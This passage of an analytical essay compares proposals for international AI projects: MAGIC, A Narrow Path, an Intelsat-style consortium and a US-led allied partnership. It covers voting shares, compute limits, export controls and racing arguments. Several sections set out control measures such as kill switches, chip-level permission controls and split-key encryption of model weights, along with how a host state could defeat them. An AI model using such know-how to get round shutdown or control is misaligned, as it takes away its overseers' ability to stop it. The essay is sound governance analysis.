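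MAGIC's members would refuse to sell such a country advanced chips, chip designs or chipmaking machines. Miotti also proposes sanctions and unspecified diplomatic measures to stop it from developing AI more intelligent than humans. This could work well against a country that has few chips and can't make its own, but China already has many. The known Chinese clusters that Abecassis and colleagues counted in 2025 held the equivalent of 231,000 H100s, enough to reach MAGIC's limit in about three hours. An export ban would only slow the growth of that stock.

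MAGIC would also share its discoveries only with its members, which makes them a club good, but non-members would probably still benefit from some of them. Chemists in other countries could analyse a new cancer drug once hospitals were using it, and members might not want to deny it to foreign patients.

Hausenloy and colleagues take encouragement from the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty under which every country eventually agreed to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The protocol restricted trade in those chemicals with countries that stayed out, which supports the idea of using trade to recruit members. But manufacturers could switch to other chemicals that did the same job, while under MAGIC companies would have to give up their best products before the project's researchers had made a safe replacement.

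The paper sets aside whether governments would agree to the ban. It suggests the United States and a few other countries could begin with national bans that would later form the basis of a treaty. Miotti hoped most of the major AI powers would sign within a year of the British summit, but they have not.

Having the leader, the United States, impose its ban first avoids the quarrel of 1946, when the United States wanted the Soviet Union to reveal its secrets first. The United States could also reverse course fairly easily by lifting its ban if China didn't follow. But China could catch up in the meantime, and it might prefer to let the United States hold back alone.

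If China never joined, MAGIC would be in a worse position than an ordinary coalition of allies. Its members would have closed their own frontier projects, and its rules would require their one remaining laboratory to stop whenever it couldn't prove its models safe. The members would then have to relax the rules or let China overtake them. The ban therefore prevents a race only if every state that could compete has joined.

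### A signatory with a covert programme

The cloud companies that would enforce the ban can block a private customer, but they can't easily refuse their own government, and a government with its own data centre doesn't need them. MAGIC therefore also needs states to check on one another. Hausenloy and colleagues mention IAEA-style inspections of data centres, while Miotti's draft treaty requires governments to report where their large concentrations of chips are, calls for ways to find undeclared ones, and protects whistleblowers. But the treaty only commits states to negotiate over letting independent investigators into their territory, which Stalin was unwilling to do.

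Under the draft treaty, states would report suspected violations to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China, the countries best placed to hide a frontier project, both have a veto. But other countries can act against a violator without the Council, as Baruch's critics pointed out, and MAGIC's members could stop selling it chips. If the violator had already stockpiled enough chips, however, an embargo would do it little harm, and inspections would have to be more reliable to deter cheating.

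*Taking control* proposes an emergency "kill switch", in which officials would tell a developer or cloud company to halt a training run or withdraw a model. Governments would hold regular drills, such as taking ChatGPT offline for a few minutes. This could stop a company that had made a dangerous mistake, but the people running a covert programme would ignore the instruction.

MAGIC's caution would also make it easier to overtake, a problem the paper doesn't discuss. If the laboratory spent several years trying to make a GPT-4-level model provably safe, a secret programme would only have to beat GPT-4 to be ahead of it. Today more than a few governments could do that. MAGIC could keep up by developing more powerful models than it released, much as the Authority of 1946 would have done weapons research, but those models would be dangerous and worth stealing.

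### A member that steals the consortium's work

A covert programme could save years of research by stealing from MAGIC. Hausenloy and colleagues rely mainly on the laboratory's security to prevent this, and argue that a large project can keep its secrets. They say the American military concealed the nature of the Manhattan Project from 1942 to 1946, although about 130,000 people worked on it at its peak. The military hid the bomb from the public, but Klaus Fuchs and other spies passed information to Moscow, so the project is a poor example of keeping secrets from a rival government.

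MAGIC would be even more exposed to leaks than the Manhattan Project, because it would have to employ scientists from rival countries. Prison might deter a scientist from selling secrets for money, but it would be much less of a deterrent to one working for their own government, since they could go home and their government would not hand them over. That government could also let them join a similar project despite the ban.

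Dividing up the work would limit what any one person could take. But a thief with a finished model's weights would have most of what mattered. The thief could run the model on far fewer chips than it took to train, so inspectors looking for large training runs might miss it.

Methods may be even more valuable. Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that MAGIC might learn how to get the same ability from a smaller model, and that applying the technique to a large model could make it much more powerful. They therefore want to vet research before sharing it, even with scientists from member countries. Members would have to trust discoveries they couldn't examine, and those without scientists in the laboratory might suspect that countries with them were using the results at home.

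The host country could also seize the whole laboratory. A neutral country too small to threaten the others, such as Singapore, might have little wish to do so, but it might also be unable to defend the site against a great power. Under the 1946 plan, the other countries could have seized plants in return, but MAGIC's members would have no other site to seize.

### *A Narrow Path*: the ban before the laboratory

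*A Narrow Path* (2024), with Miotti again as lead author, places a similar joint project within a much longer, three-phase plan. Countries first set up national institutions and laws to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years. International institutions then keep the ban from collapsing when states quarrel or somebody cheats. Humanity works towards "transformative AI under human control" only in the third phase, starting with a science of measuring intelligence and designing AI safely.

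MAGIC would have opened its laboratory and banned everyone else's work at the same time. *A Narrow Path* puts national bans first and leaves building powerful AI until last. This gives states more time to find out whether the others can keep their promises before there is a joint model to steal. But they would go many years without the joint project's most valuable benefits, which were MAGIC's main reward for joining.

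The new plan includes a joint research body called GUARD. One reader on LessWrong described it as an AI version of the Manhattan Project with a ban on competitors and more attention to long-term international stability. The reader suggested that GUARD should sell shares and access to its models, which might win over the AI companies and speed up its work. But shareholders would want returns, which would make it harder for GUARD to stop and wait for a safety breakthrough.

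*A Narrow Path* also changes enforcement by restricting what AI does as well as how much computation its training uses. One rule forbids AI systems to improve other AI systems, to prevent an intelligence explosion that might begin with a fairly small model. A reader objected that this would be either too unpopular to adopt or too weak to matter. The plan's authors replied that the rule covers only "found systems", meaning software produced by a mathematical search rather than written by a human programmer, and so leaves most ordinary software alone. The reader answered that ChatGPT and almost every other useful AI system fits that description. The reader seems right, so how burdensome the rule would be depends on how much AI research now relies on AI tools.

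In an emergency, the plan would have a cloud company or developer switch a model off. Another reader pointed out that a company might delay because it would lose money every minute the model was off, and suggested giving the switch to the regulator and letting companies sue if the regulator used it needlessly. The reader thought controls built into the chips might eventually make this possible. Such a switch would also help against a covert programme, provided its chips had those controls.

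A third reader complained that the plan gives no source for its estimate that superintelligence might cost only tens to hundreds of billions of dollars. The cost matters because it helps determine how many countries could break the ban alone. If the estimate is correct, any large economy could afford a secret attempt, although it would still need the chips.

### One laboratory and one set of mistakes

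With only one laboratory, a single theft would expose all the world's most advanced AI research. A mistaken theory of safety could also mislead everyone doing that research, because no outside team would have models powerful enough to test it independently.

Having more projects doesn't necessarily make AI safer, though. A country with several power stations can still supply electricity if one fails, but if one of several AI projects causes a global catastrophe, the others can't undo it. A second project improves safety only if it finds enough of the first one's mistakes to make up for the risk it adds.

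Hausenloy and colleagues concede that separate teams with different ideas would probably make faster progress on safety. They suggest that MAGIC could become a network of fewer than ten laboratories, each choosing its own research but coordinating with the rest. A network would preserve some variety without a commercial race, but it would also give thieves more places to break into. If the laboratories were in different countries, each host might come to think of its laboratory as a national programme. A better compromise might be one secure site with several independent teams, some of which would only look for faults in the others' models.

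The loss of competition also affects everyone who uses AI. Narrow AI would stay competitive, but people who wanted a better general model would have to wait for MAGIC to release one, and a monopoly can be slow and bureaucratic. Hausenloy and colleagues accept this drawback because they think competition makes developers careless.

### Who controls the monopoly

MAGIC would give one organisation control over the most powerful AI in the world. In *Taking control*, MAGIC also sets the limit that nobody else may exceed and certifies the regulators who supervise everyone just below it. A company's only more advanced competitor could therefore write its rules. Miotti says MAGIC would bring "democratic oversight", and Hausenloy and colleagues point out that a few private companies now make these decisions with far less outside influence. Both are fair arguments for public control of AI, but they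 don't show how members could overrule or dismiss MAGIC's leaders.

*Should there be just one western AGI project?* (2024) concludes, with great uncertainty, that merging the West's projects would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* raises the same worry about an international project, and adds that such a project might be more bureaucratic and make worse decisions than well-regulated private companies. MAGIC would be more worrying than either of these projects because nobody outside it could legally build a rival model.

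*AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence* tries to solve this by letting member states switch the central organisation off. The organisation would concentrate most frontier computing in a few secure facilities. Both it and the member states would monitor the work, and the states could respond to abuse in steps, from a shared off-switch to, in extreme cases, intervention by one state alone. This protects smaller members, but a state that can stop the project can also threaten to stop it to get its way on something else. Requiring several states to agree before using the switch would make it harder for one member to blackmail the rest, but it would also slow the response to a real danger.

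### When better algorithms lower the limit

MAGIC's limit on computation works only as long as powerful AI needs a lot of computation. As algorithms improve, developers can get the same ability with fewer operations, and eventually somebody could build a dangerous model legally. Hausenloy and colleagues would therefore lower the limit over time. Miotti's draft treaty has governments meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the limit.

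Suppose better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability tenfold every two years. To keep banning equally capable models, a limit of 10^24 FLOP in 2023 would have to fall to about 3 × 10^22 in 2026 and 10^21 in 2029. By the table's estimate, reaching the limit in a month of training would take about 32 H100s in 2026 and one in 2029. Governments might be able to monitor a few hundred large data centres, but at the 2029 limit they would have to monitor every university and small company that owned one of these chips. As the limit fell, it would also ban more narrow AI.

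A yearly review could easily fall behind, because governments would find out about a new algorithm only after its inventors had used it, and the inventors might keep it secret. One LessWrong reader of *A Narrow Path* considered this the plan's main weakness, since monitoring large data centres doesn't stop people from finding better algorithms. The rule against AI improving AI would slow part of that research, but human researchers would continue their work.

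Hausenloy and colleagues therefore have a good answer for the first few years, while the limit is still high enough to monitor after each reduction. After that, the ban would depend on MAGIC having learned how to build powerful AI safely, or how to protect people from those who build it carelessly. MAGIC becomes less likely to learn either in time the more slowly and carefully it works.

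## Intelsat and a coalition project led by the United States

MAGIC works only if nearly every capable state joins. A coalition project would start with the United States and a few allies, then give other states reasons to go along with it. Its supporters have a precedent in Intelsat, an organisation founded in 1964 that held a near-monopoly on international communications satellites for over a decade. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by Rose Hadshar and the philosopher William MacAskill, draws on Intelsat's early years to suggest ways to run an international AGI project.

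### Why Washington shared its satellites

In April 1961 the Soviet Union put the first man into space. Two days later President Kennedy asked his aides how the United States could win the space race, and they suggested a moon landing and a global system of communications satellites. In August 1962 Congress passed the Communications Satellite Act to set up a private company, COMSAT, which would build the system with other countries. By its own account, COMSAT was formed in February 1963 (COMSAT, 1978). Telephone and telegraph companies could hold half its shares and the public the other half, and the president appointed three of its fifteen directors.

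The United States had the money and technology to build the system alone. It brought in partners mainly to win over developing countries, and a system imposed by Washington would have been poor propaganda. It also needed other governments to allow ground stations on their soil and set aside radio frequencies. The likely alternative was a private monopoly run by the telephone company AT&T, whose lower-orbit satellites needed more expensive ground stations and would have served mostly rich countries.

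America's allies had little to bargain with. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system, but realised that they lacked the technology and negotiated as a bloc for the best terms they could get. Washington kept the talks out of the United Nations because it feared Soviet delays and a demand for one vote per country. The partners signed interim agreements in August 1964, two years after the act. Intelsat's first satellite went up in April 1965, and by 1969 the system reached every inhabited continent, in time to broadcast the moon landing.

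### Paying in proportion to use

Under the *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Treaty Series, 1966), each member of Intelsat had a quota, which was its percentage share of the building costs, the ownership and the votes. The negotiators based quotas on forecasts of international telephone traffic. They expected the satellites to cost $200 million, so a member with a quota of 5% owed $10 million.

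Everyone who used the satellites then paid a charge, which covered running costs and gave the investors back their capital with a return. A member therefore gained nothing by investing less than its share of the traffic. Suppose the charges include $30 million a year for the investors, and one member accounts for 20% of the traffic and so pays $6 million of that sum. If it also put up 20% of the capital, it gets the $6 million back. If it put up only 5%, it gets back $1.5 million, and the other $4.5 million goes, in effect as rent, to the members who financed the rest of its share.

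A member that paid late was automatically charged 6% interest a year and, after three months, lost its rights. If it still didn't pay, the governing committee could treat it as having left, and it would still owe its part of contracts already signed. Members could refuse to help pay for cost overruns, but their ownership and votes would shrink as others paid in their place.

Intelsat awarded contracts to the best bid and tried to spread the work in line with quotas only when two bids were about equal in price, quality and timing. Its members therefore had less assurance than CERN's members of getting their money back through contracts, but Intelsat avoided ITER's practice of making the same part in several countries.

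This arrangement depended on Intelsat being able to refuse service. No ground station could use the satellites without the committee's approval, so a country that stayed out and paid nothing got no service. A joint AI project could likewise charge for each use of its model, as long as nobody else had the weights.

Intelsat's investors could also be fairly sure that the satellites would work. With a riskier technology, a state might prefer to let others pay for the failures and then rent the successful version. The 1964 agreement discouraged waiting somewhat, because the committee set the price of joining late and latecomers together could hold no more than 17% of the quotas.

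### From an American majority to a 40% cap

Using traffic forecasts to set quotas favoured the United States, which made the most international calls. The negotiators also counted domestic calls over 2,000 kilometres, which added American traffic with Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico. Forethought puts the resulting American share at 60.1% and says it could never fall below 50.5%. These figures are slightly inconsistent, because founders' quotas shrank in proportion as latecomers joined, and a share of 60.1% could have fallen to 49.9%. A floor of 50.5% would require a starting share of nearly 61%.

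Ordinary matters needed only a simple majority, so the United States could decide them alone. Fourteen kinds of important decision, including budgets, large contracts and the type of satellite, also needed the support of other members holding at least 12.5% of the votes. Canada, Japan and Australia had 8.5% between them, so at least one European government had to agree. For some of these decisions, the threshold fell to 8.5% if there was still no agreement after sixty days. Europe could therefore delay a launch for two months but not block it permanently. In practice the members decided most things unanimously.

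In return for these terms, the United States promised to negotiate permanent ones later. Everybody expected the American lead in technology to shrink, so the allies had good reason to wait. The talks opened in 1969, and the new agreement took effect in February 1973, three years behind schedule. The delay suited the United States because the old terms stayed in force until then.

The permanent agreement, published in the United Nations Treaty Series as *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981), tied each member's investment to its actual use instead of a forecast. No member could cast more than 40% of the votes on the board, however much it used the satellites. A substantive decision needed the support of either at least four board members with two thirds of the votes or all but three board members. The United States could therefore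 block a proposal only if at least three others joined it. COMSAT, which had managed the system from the start, handed management over to Intelsat's own staff by 1979.

The members had also promised each other a single global system, and that promise weakened as satellites became easier to build. The first agreement ruled out regional systems, but the second created a procedure for approving them, under which Intelsat could only recommend whether a member should go ahead. Domestic systems competed with Intelsat in the 1970s, regional ones in the 1980s and undersea fibre-optic cables in the 1990s. Its members privatised it in 2001. As chips got cheaper, a ban on rival AI projects would face the same pressure, although one such project could do far more harm than a rival satellite.

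### The Soviet Union stays out

Any member of the UN's telecommunications agency could join Intelsat. More than sixty states belonged when the permanent agreement took effect, but the Soviet Union did not. Most of its long-distance communications were domestic, so it had little need for an international system. In 1971 it launched a rival, Intersputnik, which remained tiny by comparison. Intersputnik's founding agreement bases cooperation on the sovereignty and equality of states, whereas one country held most of the votes in Intelsat.

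China did join Intelsat in August 1977, after Taiwan's government, which had been a member as the Republic of China, left in December 1976. By then the United States had lost its majority. This suggests that a communist rival might join an American-led body, but only after Taiwan's status in it was settled and the permanent terms had reduced American control.

The Soviet Union's absence did Intelsat little harm because Soviet satellites could not shut Intelsat down or make its satellites worthless. By contrast, a state that stayed out of a joint AGI project might be able to overtake it. Intelsat also had less to keep secret than an AGI project would. Its members shared inventions from jointly funded work without royalties, but the agreement excluded anything to do with launch rockets, which could also carry nuclear warheads. The United States therefore kept the dangerous part of the technology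 and shared the rest. Separating the two would be much harder with an AGI, because the same model might design both medicines and weapons.

### Nine founders and a limit of 10^27 FLOP

In January 2026 MacAskill published "Intelsat for AGI", a plan based on the Intelsat precedent, through Forethought, with a draft treaty in plain English. By AGI he means AI that can do essentially every economically useful task more cheaply than people can. He called the plan tentative and almost certainly wrong in its details, but thought a concrete version would be easier to criticise.

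MacAskill proposes nine founding states. Five of them, the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, already share secret intelligence as the "Five Eyes". The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, supply essential parts of the chip industry. Despite its chip factories, Taiwan would not be a founder, to make it easier for China to join later. It could instead buy a stake as Chinese Taipei, a name it already uses at the World Trade Organization. MacAskill also suggests that the founders other than the United States form a coalition before they approach Washington, as the Europeans did in the 1960s.

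The project would hire one or more companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, to build the AI. It would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than any that would otherwise happen. MacAskill wants a lead big enough for the project to pause for a few months at a time, especially once AI can do much of the safety research. He accepts that this would bring AGI sooner. That trade-off is worthwhile only if the members do pause when they are ahead, and the draft treaty leaves the conditions for pausing to a safety policy that they would agree on later.

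Members would agree not to train a model with more than 10^27 FLOP outside the project without its approval. They would also have to accept oversight to show that the model wasn't learning to automate AI research. This limit is a thousand times higher than MAGIC's. Reaching it in a month would take about a million H100 chips, and the 231,000 H100 equivalents in China's known clusters in 2025 would have needed about four months. Inspectors would therefore need to watch only a few giant data centres, at least until better algorithms forced the members to lower the limit.

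MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. That is closer to Belfield's forecast for an entire cluster of chips after 2030 than to most estimates for a single run. At that cost, the United States would owe $520 billion for its 52% stake, and the eight other founders would owe $150 billion for their combined 15%. If those eight split the bill equally, each would owe about $19 billion, which New Zealand could hardly afford.

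Despite its name, the plan drops Intelsat's best protection against free-riding, which was to tie each country's payments and votes to its use of the system. The plan fixes the founders' stakes instead, however much each uses the AI. The draft treaty also has no penalty for late payment. Members would share profits in proportion to their investment, which rewards paying, but a founder that ran short of money could delay the next training run without automatically losing any rights.

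### What outsiders get for holding back

A country that doesn't join can still be "in good standing" if it has verifiably not tried to exceed the limit without permission and has not attacked the members, for instance by hacking them. It then gets cheap but restricted access to the project's models, may trade in AI products, and receives part of the equity for free. The members also promise not to use AI to violate its sovereignty. They would end all AI-related trade with any other non-member.

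The project would reserve 10% of its equity for countries in good standing, half divided equally among them and half by population. This deliberately allows free-riding on the costs to prevent defection. On a $1 trillion project, the reserved equity would be a gift of $100 billion. If the paying members covered it in proportion to their stakes, the American bill would rise from $520 billion to about $578 billion.

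If the project earned $100 billion a year and 180 countries were in good standing, each would get about $28 million from the first half, plus about 60 cents per inhabitant from the second. That is useful money for a small, poor country, but such a country wasn't going to train a frontier model anyway, so it gives up nothing and its restraint matters little. China's restraint matters much more, but it would get only roughly $0.9 billion a year, which is trivial compared with what its own AGI might be worth.

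Access to models and markets would be a bigger reward. Exclusion from trade could hurt badly once AI helped make most goods, although members would also lose their own sales to China. The promise to respect its sovereignty is probably the most valuable item on the list for a great power, but it is also the hardest to rely on, because members might be strong enough to break it safely by the time it mattered. The draft treaty also doesn't say who would verify that outsiders had kept below the limit, or how inspectors would get into their data centres.

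### Could the United States decide alone?

The plan gives the United States 52% of the equity, the other eight founders 15% together, and states in good standing 10%, with the remaining 23% for sale to anyone else who joins. Votes are proportional to equity, and most questions need only a simple majority, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions need two thirds of the votes. These include which company builds the AI, what values and limits it is trained to have, when to deploy a model, when to release its weights, and whether an outsider is in good standing.

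If every share carries a vote, the United States needs other members' votes to pass major decisions. The nine founders together hold 67%, just over two thirds, so they could pass anything if they all agreed. If a founder with more than a third of a percentage point refused, the United States would need votes from the buyers or the states in good standing. The buyers and those states could never block the founders with their combined 33%.

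However, companies that buy equity can't vote. If they bought the entire 23%, only 77% of the equity would carry votes, and the American share of the vote would be 52/77, or 67.5%, enough for the United States to pass major decisions by itself. The reserved 10% might not carry votes either, because the draft treaty lists influence over decisions as a benefit that members get *in addition* to those of states in good standing.

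| Which shares carry votes | United States | All nine founders |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 52% | 67% |
| All except the reserved 10% | 57.8% | 74.4% |
| All except the 23%, which companies buy | 67.5% | 87% |
| Founders' shares only | 77.6% | 100% |

Companies would have to buy 22 of the 23 points to give Washington two thirds of the vote if the reserved shares are counted, but only 12 if they aren't. Many of the companies rich enough to invest are American, so the more American companies invested, the less say America's allies would have.

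The main text of the proposal protects against this by also requiring two thirds of the founding states to agree to major decisions. That is six of the nine, so the United States would need five allies. However, the voting clause of the draft treaty omits this rule and requires only two thirds of the vote share. The omission may be an oversight, but whether the treaty includes the rule would determine whether the allies had a veto. Intelsat's founders wrote the equivalent rule into the treaty itself, including the exact percentage that Washington needed from others.

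The list of major decisions also omits permission for a member to train above 10^27 FLOP and changes to that limit. If both count as ordinary decisions, the United States could use its majority to approve its own national project, or raise the limit until the project no longer needed approval. Enforcement is a major decision, but a vote to punish the United States couldn't reach two thirds without American votes. MacAskill could fix most of this by adding both items to the list and barring a member from voting on its own case.

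### If the leading member takes the model

The McMahon Act of 1946 showed that a leading partner can cut off the others once it has what it needs. MacAskill worries that the United States might seize the data centres after the project builds AGI, and he proposes three technical safeguards that do not depend on winning a vote.

The project would first spread its data centres across the founding countries, with half the computing power in the United States. If Washington seized its half during a training run, it could continue the run at only half speed, so a run with three months left would take six. The allies could continue the run on the other half, though eight governments would have to agree. But Washington could also requisition chips from American companies, which in 2025 had far more computing power than the other rich democracies. And a finished model needs much less computing power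 to run than to train. Spreading out the data centres could therefore give the allies some time before AGI exists, but much less afterwards.

The leaders of all the founding states would also have access to kill switches for the data centres. If a switch works by sending the chips a stop signal, the host could cut the cable or post soldiers outside the building. A safer design would make the chips stop unless they kept receiving permission. In his discussion of export controls, Belfield describes a related system in which chips cannot start a training run until every party has approved it cryptographically. But he expects such features to take years of research. A host that physically held the chips and had help from the American firms that designed them would also be best placed to defeat these features.

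Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, a newsletter version of the same proposal, concedes in a footnote that the United States plausibly "wouldn't stand for" foreign kill switches. It offers a milder variant, suggested by the researcher Lukas Finnveden, in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only its own. If ownership followed the founders' equity, the allies could destroy about 22% of the chips between them. Doing so would be expensive, but the United States would still have the remaining 78%. Any ally whose chips were on American soil might also be unable to reach them.

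The project would also encrypt the weights, split the key among the founders, and require six of the nine to unlock it. One method is Shamir's Secret Sharing. Suppose three allies want any two of them to be able to recover a secret number, 7. They take a straight line that starts at 7, such as *y* = 7 + 3*x*, and each keeps one point on it. At *x* = 1, 2 and 3, the heights are 10, 13 and 16. Any two points are enough to draw the line and read off the 7, but a single point is useless because lines with every possible starting height pass through it. For six keys out of nine, the allies would use a curve that takes six points to draw. (Real systems do the arithmetic with remainders after division by a large prime number, so that fewer points reveal nothing at all.)

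The mathematics is sound, and five founders who conspired would learn nothing about the secret. But a computer normally has to decrypt the weights to run the model, so while the model serves customers from American data centres, the decrypted weights are in the memory of chips there. Specialised hardware can hide them from the operator, though it is hard to be confident that it would stop a state with years of physical access from extracting them. The split key therefore protects a stored copy much better than a running one, and an AGI is of little use unless it is running. The key also doesn't protect the training methods, which the American contractor's engineers would know.

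Even together, the safeguards would probably not hold against a determined American government after AGI exists. They would still be worth having, because Washington couldn't take over quietly, and an official who tried would need help from many engineers and soldiers, any of whom might refuse or warn the allies. Before AGI exists, the allies have stronger leverage, since they can withhold the machines and materials that chip factories need. But this would take effect slowly, because the chips already in American data centres would keep working, and Taiwan's factories, the most important, lie outside the founding group.

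In 2025, Hadshar and MacAskill left open whether members could enforce commitments against a member that gained a decisive advantage. The new plan doesn't really answer this. It copies Intelsat's temporary arrangement and promises permanent terms within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. In the 1960s the allies could expect their position to improve while they waited, but five years after AGI the United States might be so far ahead that it would have no reason to give anything up. The allies would do better to settle the permanent terms while the United States still needs their support.

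### Belfield's allied partnership

Belfield models his coalition of the US government, its allies and Western companies partly on the F-35 fighter jet programme. The United States leads the programme, with the American company Lockheed Martin as the main contractor, and allies such as Britain, Italy and the Netherlands contribute money and parts. Allies that pay more get more of the technology, earlier access and a better chance of winning contracts. Belfield acknowledges that the programme is notorious for running late and over budget.

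He rejects a joint project with China for two reasons. The first is that CERN, ITER and the International Space Station could include adversaries because they had little military value, whereas frontier AI may be a vital strategic asset. The second is that he thinks the risk of espionage and theft would be unacceptable once Chinese staff worked inside the project. This second reason is strong if the aim is to stay ahead of China. It is weaker if the two countries would share the finished model, because neither would need to steal it. But each would still have to worry that the other was using the joint work to speed up a secret programme at home.

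| | Intelsat for AGI | Allied partnership |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | Votes by equity, with two thirds for major decisions | The United States decides after consulting the others |
| Data centres | Half in the United States, half in other founding states | In the United States |
| Frontier work outside | Forbidden above 10^27 FLOP without approval | Legal, but the project gets the best chips first |
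| Allies' protection | Founders' vote, kill switches, split key | The right to leave and take their resources with them |
| China | May buy a stake, or stay out in good standing | Excluded, with arms control agreements later |

The allies in Belfield's coalition have no formal power, so their influence depends on how much damage they could do by leaving. They could pool their chips, machines and researchers in a project of their own, and run it on cheap Canadian, French and Scandinavian electricity. Belfield doubts that the threat is credible, because Japan, South Korea and Taiwan rely on the United States for their defence, but he thinks it might still give the allies enough leverage to be included properly.

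He also considers letting licensed companies or agencies in each member country hold a copy of the finished model, much as a central plant sends enriched uranium to power stations. An ally with its own copy couldn't lose access overnight, which may be better protection than a kill switch. But each copy would increase the risk of theft, and inspectors would have to check that no licence holder had duplicated the model or retrained it for dangerous purposes. The ally would still depend on the United States for the next version.

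The partnership would grow in stages. The members would order the next generation of chips in advance, train one model as a pilot, and pay for a larger cluster only if the pilot went well. Later, chipmakers would sell their newest products first, and perhaps exclusively, to the project, so private developers would have to join it or settle for older chips. This staged approach avoids a formal ban and lets members stop paying after any stage, but private and national projects would continue alongside the joint one for years. A government could also use what it learned from the partnership to help its own firms.

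### China outside the coalition

A coalition that excludes its main rival may provoke the race it hopes to win. MacAskill lists this as a disadvantage of his plan compared with a United Nations project, and according to the 2025 report, including China could reduce racing and the risk of war. People disagree about how hard China is racing, but a Western monopoly on AGI would give it a reason to try harder.

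MacAskill would let China join as an ordinary member, but on poor terms. Even if China bought the entire 23% and every state in good standing voted with it, they would have 33% of the votes, a third of a percentage point short of blocking a united group of founders. China would also have to stop its own frontier training and trust data centres in countries that are nearly all American military allies. It joined Intelsat on better terms and with much less at stake.

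Belfield thinks a rival that can't win the race can accept American dominance, make a deal, or try to stop the project with measures ranging from sanctions and cyberattacks to a blockade or military strikes. He thinks an attempt to stop the project is less likely if allies share control, since that makes a surprise attack by the United States harder. The project could also share details of its training runs and edited safety results with Beijing. Both measures would help reassure Beijing about a sudden attack. They would do less if it mainly fears a slow and permanent loss of independence, since the coalition's lead would be larger than any the United States could have alone.

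The coalition would also control most of the chips, and Belfield wants it to keep denying the best ones to China. This would slow a covert programme, but it would also leave China with less to lose by refusing the coalition's rules. Offering China chips in return for verified restraint would give it more reason to cooperate. MacAskill's draft offers chips only to members, so China would still not get them if it limited its AI development without joining.

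### Slow decisions and concentrated power

MacAskill fears bureaucracy, which might let rivals overtake the project or lead it into a fatal mistake in handling powerful AI. The American majority partly addresses this, because Washington could settle everyday questions without calling a meeting. But decisions about deployment, the choice of developer and the AI's values would still need the agreement of five allied governments. A two-month wait did little harm to a satellite launch, but members might need to decide within hours whether to shut down an AI that was improving itself. It would help to let a few members stop the AI quickly but require many to restart it, although members could abuse the power to stop it.

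Intelsat gives some support to both sides. Its members reached their first agreement quickly because they were few and the United States was much stronger than the rest. In AI, the United States depends more on its allies for chips and researchers. Hadshar and MacAskill point out that this dependence makes a fairer deal possible but also makes it slower to reach, because more governments can hold out.

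The plan would also concentrate a great deal of power in a few countries. The nine founders have roughly 9% of the world's people and would hold 67% of the equity. MacAskill admits that this is unrepresentative and unjust to most of humanity, but sees no other arrangement that the US government would accept. He argues that democratic partners would insist on checks because each fears domination by the others, and that few democratic leaders want to be dictators. Under the draft treaty, the AI should not be loyal to any single country or person.

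This argument is more convincing for a coalition of equals than for one in which a single government has most of the votes, half the computers and the companies that do the work. If an American president wanted to abuse the project, the allies could refuse to approve major decisions, but they couldn't remove the people in charge. Belfield would rely on Congress and the courts for oversight, which could protect Americans but offers foreigners little protection. Capping any member's votes at 40%, as Intelsat later did, would be a simple improvement, though the United States accepted that cap only after years of control.

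MacAskill tells Americans that the plan would let them entrench their dominance and share the cost, and tells allies that it would restrain the United States. Both can be true up to a point, since the United States may give up little by accepting some limits. But the stronger the safeguards, the less likely the United States is to sign. MacAskill thinks it would be most willing if its leaders expected an intelligence explosion, but he considers it more likely that they won't. In a footnote to the Forethought version, he says he has become more hesitant about the whole idea, partly because ordinary commercial incentives might be enough to make AI safe.

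## National programmes and the argument for racing

The coalitions that MacAskill and Belfield propose would require the United States to share the proceeds of AGI with its allies, and perhaps some control over it, whereas a national programme would not. Supporters of a national programme also think the United States has no time to negotiate, because China would use the delay to get ahead.

### The case for getting there first

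In its 2024 report, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The comparison is loose, because the government owned the Manhattan Project's plants, while the Commission wanted the government to sign long-term contracts with leading AI, cloud computing and data centre companies.

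Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define racing as basing one's decisions about frontier AI on the wish to reach AGI first. A racing government avoids rules that would slow its own developers and tries to slow its rivals.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential case for racing in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expects superintelligence to bring a decisive economic and military advantage, and fears that in the wrong hands it could make totalitarian rule permanent. He considers the danger of losing control of AI another reason to race. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, he writes that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". A country that was a year ahead could stop for six months to work on safety and still be six months ahead, whereas a country with a one-month lead could hardly stop at all. Armstrong and colleagues' model supports this point,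 because its leader takes more care when it knows its lead is long. Aschenbrenner therefore puts cooperation after the race, when Washington could negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength.

Slowing down might also slow safety research. Researchers can't be sure that a method for controlling today's AI will work on a much stronger system until they can study that system. They also hope AI will eventually do much of this research.

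Advocates of racing doubt that rivals would keep a pact. The forum post *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* quotes one of them, Hunter Ash, who thinks compliance with any treaty would be "near-impossible to enforce" and that the loser could never catch up. A government that believes both claims has good reason to avoid a shared project, because a partner with a hidden laboratory could win while the others kept the rules.

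By early 2025 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, had both said that democracies needed to develop AGI before authoritarian states did. Their companies stand to gain from government support, and OpenAI has cited competition with China when opposing rules on copyrighted material. These interests are a reason to check their claims about China, though they don't make the claims false.

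### What Washington has done since

The Trump administration quickly adopted the language of racing. Its July 2025 AI Action Plan has "Winning the Race" in the title and calls victory imperative for the United States and its allies.

In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission with an executive order that compared its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's. Under the order, the Department of Energy combines its national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data in a platform for AI-assisted research, with help from private companies. The mission resembles the Commission's proposal in its rhetoric and its use of contractors. But it aims to speed up scientific discovery, and the frontier companies still build general AI as private projects.

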